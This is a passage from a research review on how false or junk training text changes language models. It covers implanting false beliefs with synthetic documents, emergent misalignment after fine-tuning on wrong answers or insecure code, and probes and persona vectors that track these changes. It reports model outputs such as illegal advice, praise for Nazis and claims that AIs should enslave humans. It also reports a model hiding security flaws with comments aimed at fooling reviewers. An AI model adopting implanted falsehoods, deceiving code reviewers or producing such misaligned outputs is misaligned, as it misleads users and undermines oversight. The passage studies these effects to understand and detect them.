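In a further experiment, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on passages that described 183 people as charged repeated the number in 41.7% of answers, but never claimed that anyone had been arrested. Passages that used the arrest wording led models to make false assertions with either number. The models had learned the number and the accusation separately.

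When asked directly how many people police had charged, the model answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers used these replies to decide whether the count exceeded 50 or 100, which the true figure of 24 does not. Wrong decisions still rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies had only changed from 183 to 133, which is also above both limits. Wrong decisions rose with neutral training too, from 55 to 68, so the false posts don't explain all of the errors. With corrected training, there were 48 wrong decisions at the end.

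This case covers one story, with three runs per condition, and the number of false narrative answers varied between runs from 2 to 8 out of 12. The paper's main text names the model as Qwen3.5, but its appendix names it as Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Facebook experiment is still more realistic than the capital experiments, because the false passages came from real posts and no prompt supplied the false claim.

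### Junk text that need not be false

Continued pretraining can also damage a model when nobody selects the text for being false. Xing and colleagues trained four models on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B from the popularity experiment, where junk meant short, popular posts. One test consists of science questions that require step-by-step reasoning. The other, RULER, requires finding information in long texts.

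| Training | Science questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Control posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Half junk, half control | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Junk posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The scores fell as the share of junk rose. When Xing and colleagues chose junk by its content, such as conspiracy theories, the loss was smaller and disappeared once control posts made up 20% of the mix. The posts that were more likely to contain falsehoods did less harm to reasoning than posts chosen for being short and popular. This comparison can't isolate the effect of truth, because neither experiment matched true posts with false ones.

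Over 70% of the wrong answers to the science questions contained no reasoning, and after junk training 84% contained none. Training on short posts seems to have made the model answer too quickly. Selecting posts by length alone lowered its science score by 10.0 points relative to the control, and selecting by popularity alone lowered it by 16.6 points.

Xing and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage with further training. Even after training on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17.3 points below the starting model on science questions and 9 points below it on RULER. They infer "persistent representational drift", a lasting change in how the model encodes information.

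The main text supports this inference with test scores, not measurements of activations. Incomplete recovery could mean that internal representations changed, but it could also mean that the repair data were a poor match for the skills the junk data had weakened, or that the model still tended to answer briefly. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, the damaged model skipped reasoning about as often as it had before the damage. The stronger model may have supplied some of the missing reasoning, but the result suggests that part of the problem was how the damaged model responded.

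### What different amounts of false text can show

The controlled experiments suggest that models' direct answers depend on the balance between true and false statements in the new text. Tian and Rizoiu trained their smaller Qwen models on 465 true sentences about each target capital, along with the added false ones. These models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases with 500 false sentences and in every case with 1,000. When the new text contained no true statements about the targets, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B preferred all 12 false capitals after only 128 false sentences for each.

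This comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ, but Churina and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Few answers change at the lowest share of false passages they tested, where true passages outnumber false ones nine to one. Neither study gives a threshold for ordinary pretraining, where other text usually contradicts a falsehood far more often.

Even after training on an overwhelming amount of false text, a model can still answer some kinds of question truthfully. In an extreme test, Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements, added 800 false ones per country and trained a 1.5B model only on the answer words. The model then gave the false capital on all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the true capital. But it answered truthfully in 10 of 11 cases when the question went from city to country, and when asked to judge the 11 false statements, it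 rejected them all.

The model therefore seems to retain both the true and false answers, with the form of the question determining which one it gives. It is less clear whether the model still represents the false sentence as false or has stored separate answers for different kinds of question. The logit lens can't settle this because it shows which word the model ranks highest at each layer, but not whether the model classifies the whole sentence as true.

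## Implanting single false facts with synthetic documents

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" may still answer truthfully when the question is worded differently. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to produce a broader change. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which Slocum and colleagues and Sutradhar and Roger later adapted.

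### Building a world around one claim

The researchers start with a "universe context", a description of the invented world several paragraphs long that includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. They condense it into a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it online, such as news articles or textbooks, and proposes specific documents of each kind. It then writes the documents, criticises its drafts and revises them. The researchers train the target model on the revised documents with the ordinary pretraining loss.

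The long description settles details that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether the Earth's year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Without a shared description, two documents might contradict each other on these details.

Models trained only on the synthetic documents kept bringing up the implanted subject. For example, a model trained on a false account of how an ALS drug won approval might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document, leaving the tag out of the loss. The model then learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag, but still accepted the claim when the tag was absent. These steps reduced the unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them. SDF also leaves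 traces in a model's activations on unrelated text.

### Four tests of an implanted claim

Wang and colleagues implanted 12 false claims in Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models. Four concerned events after the model's training data ended. Another four concerned earlier events, including a claim that Saudi Arabia competed with eleven other countries to host the 2034 World Cup, when it was the only bidder. The last four were egregiously false, including a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

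They used four tests. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions about details of the invented world. In the second, it chose between the true and false versions. In the third, it answered an open question, and another language model judged which version the answer fitted. In the fourth, it read descriptions of both worlds and reasoned about which was more likely to be real.

Trained models mostly gave answers that matched the false version on the first three tests, even for egregious claims. On the fourth, they scored lower on less plausible claims. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law rejected it when given descriptions of both laws.

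The scores for recent events should be interpreted with care. Wang and colleagues chose surprising true events, so the starting model already found some of the false versions more plausible than the true ones. The starting model also refused to answer about half of the open questions about events before and after the cutoff, while the trained model refused about a fifth. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, so the two models' scores cover different sets of answers.

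A model can act on a falsehood that it rejects on reflection. The researchers taught a model the egregious claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. When told to hide security flaws in its code, the model sometimes added such comments, which would help someone find the flaws, even though it scored close to zero on the two-world test for this claim. But stating the claim in the prompt produced the same behaviour, so SDF wasn't necessary here.

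### Prompts, edits and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that use less compute, testing 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used Wang and colleagues' three groups of claims and added a fourth group of subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.

For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best for each claim. The third method, AlphaEdit, is a form of mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly. It treats part of the network as a lookup table in which the activation at the last word of a subject is the key. The edit changes the answer that key retrieves, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

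This kind of edit suits a single association better than a story. Slocum and colleagues had to split each invented world into short sentences and make a separate edit for each. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "2022 Kansas abortion" identifies it but makes the key less precise, because the activation at the subject's last word also carries information about everything before it. Generating more rewrites of each sentence didn't consistently improve the results.

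The researchers tested generality, which is whether a model uses the false claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and SDF models usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, although less reliably for egregious claims in practical tasks, while edited models mostly didn't. The judge skipped ambiguous answers, so these results cover only answers that favoured either the true or the false version.

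SDF models usually kept the false claim when researchers challenged it, while prompted models often gave it up. The main exception was egregious claims. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. In these debates, some SDF models tried to persuade the critic by citing details from the invented world.

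Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and tried different ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, past which it only repeated itself. None of them consistently weakened its belief in the claims. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose the implanted figure of 450 °F. It rarely revised a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. A model trained to question its own assumptions might be better at rejecting implanted claims.

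Across open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false facts stayed level or rose with size. A claim's plausibility to the starting model better predicted whether implanting it succeeded. The log probability the starting model gave the false option accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

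Implanting egregious claims also requires more varied text. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 once, belief in the claim about code comments fell from 80% to 50% on open questions. Belief in the more plausible claims fell only a little.

### Implanted claims in the activations

Slocum and colleagues fitted a truth probe at layer 35 of the edited Llama model, using 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They counted an implant as successful only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. By this measure, both prompting and SDF usually succeeded, except on the most egregious claims. Wang and colleagues had found similar results for SDF using probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama.

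Prompting can also make a standard probe label false claims as true, but prompted models abandon many of those claims when challenged. A "true" label therefore doesn't establish a lasting belief. It may reflect what the model accepts for the purposes of the current text.

In a harder test, the researchers looked for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, each about a different subject, and included 20 more subjects with no implanted claims. They fitted a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true claims served as a control, because without them the probe could succeed by detecting anything learned from synthetic documents.

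This probe identified most of the false claims. It missed the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Linear probes fitted in this way could not distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge, but a probe fitted on more examples might.

Detection also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe might have detected that the documents presented the claim as strange. The synthetic documents contained more words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" than ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues also broke the probe's direction down into simpler features, and found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed.

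Changing one belief can also change others. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but its unrelated control beliefs changed too. An 8-billion-parameter model's control beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs didn't always update.

### Why consistency matters more than realism

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a set that contradicted the invented world in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise separate copies of the set, improving a different feature in each. Making the documents consistent or their support for the claim more direct substantially raised the model's belief in the claim, while making them more realistic had a much smaller effect.

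One simple explanation is the training loss. If 90% of the documents give a temperature of 450 °F and the rest give 350 °F, the loss is lowest when the model gives 450 a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. With a 60–40 split, the loss is lowest at odds of only 1.5 to 1. A placeholder in place of a baker's name affects how the model predicts names, but not how it predicts the temperature.

A mistake in the earlier work also shows that the benefit of added consistency depends on how inconsistent the documents were to begin with. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts greatly increased belief. They later found that the model writing the drafts had never received the description of the invented world, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

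Slocum and colleagues rewrote their final documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and belief in the false facts hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn which sources to trust, which seems to conflict with this result. But their markers showed which statements agreed with the rest of the training data. In an SDF corpus, every source supports the same claim, so the name of a famous institution doesn't help the model predict the temperature that follows. Testing whether credibility matters when sources disagree would require a corpus in which reputable and dubious sources contradict each other.

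The variety of the training documents affects how widely a model applies an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were only paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety barely changed results on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect tasks, so a study that only asks direct questions would miss the effect.

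Models usually came to believe the implanted claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The change to the weights can be very small. The researchers normally train LoRA adapters of rank 64, which are compact additions to a model's weight matrices. A rank-1 adapter, which can change each matrix only along a single pattern, implanted claims poorly after one pass through the documents but strongly after ten.

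### Documents that call their own claim false

A warning attached to a false claim may do little if the loss still rewards the model for predicting the claim's text. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that belief in false claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after training on documents that called the claims false, compared with 92.4% after training on documents without the warnings. The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. Slocum and colleagues' notices had likewise weakened belief in only the most implausible claims.

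For a document that consists of a warning $w$ followed by a text $c$ that asserts the claim, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(w) - \log p(c \mid w)$$

The second term trains the model to produce the claim after the warning. The same weights produce the claim in other contexts, and nothing in these documents penalises the model for repeating it there, although the model could in principle learn to produce it only after a warning and leave its other answers unchanged. Slocum and colleagues' tag similarly influences when a model mentions a claim much more than whether the model accepts it.

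On this account, the position of the negation should matter. "The following is false. Bakers bake cakes at 450 °F" contains a complete assertion of the claim, and the model trains on every word. "Bakers do not bake cakes at 450 °F" doesn't contain that assertion, because the negation comes between the subject and the temperature. "Bakers bake cakes at 350 °F, not 450 °F" also trains the model on the right temperature. The loss alone isn't enough to predict how well a model would learn from each wording, but it gives a reason to expect warnings in separate sentences to be the weakest.

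### Labelled falsehoods as a remedy

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose making models more truthful by fine-tuning them on false claims that are explicitly labeled as false and paired with corrections. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, they call this model immunization and recommend that these pairs make up 5–10% of fine-tuning data.

The training data combined 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had rejected with 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. Across four open models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The rejection rate on 200 false claims held out of training rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. The table shows how the results for Mistral-7B changed with the share of labelled falsehoods.

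| Labelled falsehoods | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The effect partly carried over to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims.

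The first row describes a model with no further training, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the ordinary questions would have had alone. The rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Raza and colleagues recognise the risk of over-refusal but leave it to future work. TruthfulQA can't rule out over-refusal either, since answering "no" scores well on many of its questions. The results show that the models became more likely to reject claims, but not that they became better at telling true claims from false ones.

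Even so, the gains don't have to conflict with *Negation Neglect*. The two kinds of training text differ in format. If the false claim appears as a user's message and the correction $r$ as the reply, and the loss covers only the reply, then

$$L = -\log p(r \mid c)$$

No term in the training objective teaches the model to produce the false claim. Raza and colleagues say their objective penalises endorsing a falsehood and rewards correcting it. That fits this format, although they don't specify which tokens the loss covers.

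An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that it matters which tokens a model is trained on. They implanted false claims with invented conversations instead of documents. Training on both sides of the conversations worked as well as training on documents, but training only on the assistant's replies produced less belief. The assistant asserted the false claims in these conversations, so the experiment didn't directly test what happens when it corrects them.

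The studies also differ in repetition. The 1,611 labelled claims cover many subjects, while SDF typically needs thousands of documents about a single claim before a model believes it. Raza and colleagues also tested how models responded to new falsehoods, whereas *Negation Neglect* tested whether models believed the claims their training documents described. A model could become more sceptical of unfamiliar claims while coming to believe some of those it trained on.

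The format explanation is plausible but untested. A fair test would present the same false claims equally often in documents with warnings and in exchanges where the reply corrects them. It would then measure how much the model believes those claims and how often it rejects new ones, both true and false. Until then, it seems safer to train a model to reply to labelled falsehoods than to write documents containing them.

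### False facts supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 false facts. They put a tag stating the relevant fact before each document and computed the loss only on the document. They also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Finally, they added ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag.

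They then put facts in the tag that the model had never trained on. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model's rate of belief was 0.09. The rate was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and rose to 0.86 after 10,000, or by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in facts. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

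The rule about mentioning the prompt greatly affects these figures. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the original model followed the fact in 30% of answers, but did so without citing its source in only 8%. After training with 500 documents per fact, the figures were 57% and 32%. So part of the increase in "belief" comes from the model no longer citing its source.

The trained model did nearly as well as SDF on indirect questions and rough estimates, but worse when users pushed back. It did worst on claims about events after its training data ended, which are among the easiest to implant with SDF. It had no other information about these events, so it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt.

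Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to reward the model for treating the fact as true and never naming the tag. This raised the belief rate under push-back but slightly lowered it on questions that took the truth for granted. They warn that such training could teach a model not to mention the fact's source without changing what it believes. Because the reward is nearly the same as the measure of success, a higher score after this training is weaker evidence that the model believes the fact.

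The researchers therefore also examined activations with a Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but first applies a fitted map that estimates how a middle layer's activation will affect the final layer. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output while the model answered. In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the tag contained a false fact than when the prompt was empty. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

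This is some evidence that the model doesn't internally mark the fact as false, but the measure has weaknesses. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model, so it could miss doubt that the trained model encodes differently. In the trained models, readings were also lower for false statements outside the tag, though not as low as for those inside it, so training may have reduced such signals in general. In the method's favour, the prompt-trained model kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones, which SDF on a single fact had weakened.

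The tag experiment also shows that a model can confine a belief to one context. At the lowest of three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, the model believed a fact when the tag stated it, but without the tag believed it no more than before training. At the two higher rates, the belief spread to prompts without the tag. This suggests that training settings might also affect how strongly a model comes to believe a claim that appeared with a warning, although a warning helps the model predict a document much less than a tag that states the fact.

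### What a belief test can establish

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that measurement is the central difficulty in this research. On this view, models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than crisp beliefs that a test can check, and a new test may only identify another tendency.

The objection does little to weaken findings about particular tendencies, such as an SDF model using 450 °F in oven code and defending that temperature in a debate. It also applies equally to a falsely trained model and its matched control, so their results on the same test can be compared without a theory of belief.

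Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a false world was real. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models held up much better under that instruction, so simple pretence doesn't explain their answers. However, this test wouldn't detect a model that pretended under every kind of questioning.

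Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which a model should be unable to distinguish its implanted beliefs from its true ones even after being fine-tuned to do so. Slocum and colleagues' harder probe is a mild version of this test, since it fits only a linear boundary and does not change the model's weights. Most of the implanted falsehoods fail even this version.

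## Fine-tuning on wrong answers and changes in model character

Synthetic documents teach a model that something is true. Fine-tuning on questions and answers also shows the model how an assistant behaves, because every example contains a reply to a user. If the replies are wrong, the model may learn the false claims in them, or it may become the kind of assistant that gives wrong answers. In the second case, it should also give wrong answers on subjects that the training did not cover.

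### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also answered harmless questions with illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

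Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the assistant's replies. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions were put inside a similar classroom request.

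Insecure code is harmful but isn't a false statement, so researchers have to train models on wrong answers to find out whether falsehood can have the same effect.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each query. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

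GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the incorrect datasets, but not on the correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so factual errors alone didn't raise the misalignment score. The maths set had a similar effect to the others, even though wrong maths answers are rarely harmful.

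Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers treated as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

The main result might also have come from the prompt that told GPT-4o to write the wrong answers, because training on those answers might pass on the attitude that the prompt produced. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. Misalignment still rose, even though the grader supplied only a score and no text to imitate. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

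In training sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. Fine-tuning on text written by people produced broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

### A toxic persona in the activations

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each activation $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, called features:

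$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given token. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text. They measured how much the average strength of each of its 2.1 million features increased from the original model to the fine-tuned one on the same 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 features that strengthened most, added each one separately to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

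The most effective of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activation increased more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

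Changing the toxic persona feature changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence of the feature's role than a probe's accuracy would be. However, the feature does not detect falsehood. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Training on false text could therefore change what a model asserts without activating the toxic persona.

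Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues think the model learns many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the ones that would give such answers. Joshi and colleagues explained Alpaca's untruthfulness in much the same way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this account some support, since directions extracted early in pretraining for character traits still steer the finished assistant.

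Further training on good data seems to reverse the change quickly. Training the insecure-code model on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1% after 35 updates, and training it on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. But ordinary test questions may miss remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt told it to format them as Python strings, as in coding tasks. False data in real training sets is usually diluted in this way, so a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that a model's character hasn't changed.

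### Persona vectors and the shared direction

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find features first and then interpret them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, start with a trait, such as evil, and look for its direction. They give a model system prompts that call for the trait or its opposite, and take the difference between the average activations, much as a mass-mean probe does for true and false statements. This difference is the persona vector, and projecting an activation onto it measures how far the activation lies in the direction of the trait. According to Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and colleagues found that how far a model shifts along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much it then shows the trait. Chen and colleagues' datasets contained two levels of mistake, and training on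 invalid solutions to maths problems made models more inclined to evil. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to identify suspicious datasets before training.

Misalignment would be simple to monitor if one direction in a model's activations controlled it regardless of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on different datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports recommendations. They subtracted each model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, and the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing a single direction from the activations realigned models trained on different datasets.

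Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same similarity among advice and chat datasets, but not between these and code datasets. The table gives average cosine similarities with the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice.

| Model | Other training set | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Insecure code | −0.04 |
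| Qwen2.5-32B | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | The medical advice rewritten as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | The aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

When Li and colleagues removed the medical Olmo model's own direction, its misalignment rate fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. This test used only one pair of models, but together with the similarities it suggests that the shared direction is specific to similarly formatted datasets.

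They also dispute that the model adopts a new character wholesale. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave their most harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closest to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this. The harmfulness scores came from GPT-5.4 and correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6, so they are rather noisy.

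Other results also suggest that the change depends on the prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no stable internal sign of misalignment. Representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

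### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. Soligo, Turner and their coauthors tried to produce such a model, as they describe in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, about 60% of the model's medical answers and 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The researchers then added a penalty for changing the original model's predictions on other subjects:

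$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the predictions have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With a large penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

The broad solution also fitted the medical data better, with a smaller change to the weights. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical, and the training loss is large each time it fails. A commenter doubted this, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The measurements explain why training settles on the broad solution once both are available, but not why pretraining makes broad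 misalignment so easy to represent.

### Five levels of wrongness

Bad medical advice is both false and dangerous, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried to isolate falsehood by using wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote the answers and then rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In one example, the answers place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the lowest level, in London at the middle one and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

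The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers from each level, and on correct answers as a control. They removed the instructions to answer wrongly, so the model saw only questions and answers. In maths, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. General ability mostly stayed the same, though scores fell on some tests.

In all four domains, misalignment was higher when the original model gave the training answers less probability. The correlations were above 0.8 in magnitude on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on questions from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each domain has only five levels of wrongness, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.8 in magnitude about one time in ten. The same trend in all four domains makes chance a much less likely explanation.

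These results seem to conflict with the finding that subtle errors misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obvious ones. Perhaps GPT-4o could recognise even the subtle errors because it had written them, whereas many answers at the lowest of the five levels are nearly correct. The rule for handling absurd replies may also have hidden some of the effect of obvious errors.

After fine-tuning, the Qwen model's written answers were about as wrong as its training data. When it chose between true and wrong answers, its probabilities still favoured the true ones. But the more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly a truth probe separated answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between the measures "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

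### Twelve facts changed one at a time

Nobody would deliberately train a model that the Eiffel Tower floats in the sea, but developers do update single facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore selected 12 facts that the original model clearly held to be true. For each one, a model answered questions under three kinds of instruction:

- **True:** a short account of the real events, such as the UK's vote to leave the EU in 2016.
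- **Instructed-false:** an order to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit that this is false.
- **Immersive-false:** a description of a world in which Remain won, with the consequences, and a statement that the model knows this to be true.

The researchers again removed the instructions before training. Models trained on the true answers stayed at the base rate of concerning replies, while those trained on false answers did not. To measure how far the original belief survived, the researchers used a truth probe's scores $s$ on true and false statements about the fact:

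$$m = \frac{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

The denominator $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores on unrelated prompts. A positive margin means the probe still ranks the true version higher, and a negative margin means it now ranks the false version higher.

Across the instructed-false models, misalignment rose with this margin, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The Pluto model was more misaligned than its margin predicts. The paper adds "excluding Pluto" when it repeats the 0.96 figure, so that correlation seems to be based on 11 facts.

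Immersive answers caused less misalignment than instructed ones for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions, and for 11 of the 12 on the AISI questions, where the two were level for a fact about mitochondria. The gap was widest for the facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some news events, such as a Nobel prize. Most of the models trained on immersive answers had negative margins, so by this measure they had come to believe the false version.

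### Does surviving disbelief cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that a model becomes misaligned when it asserts something it still disbelieves. This explanation fits the single-fact results well, but the two experiments rely on different measures of disbelief. In the experiment with five levels, the truth remains clear in the multiple-choice probabilities but is blurred in the probe's results. In the single-fact experiment, the evidence that the model retains the truth comes from the probe.

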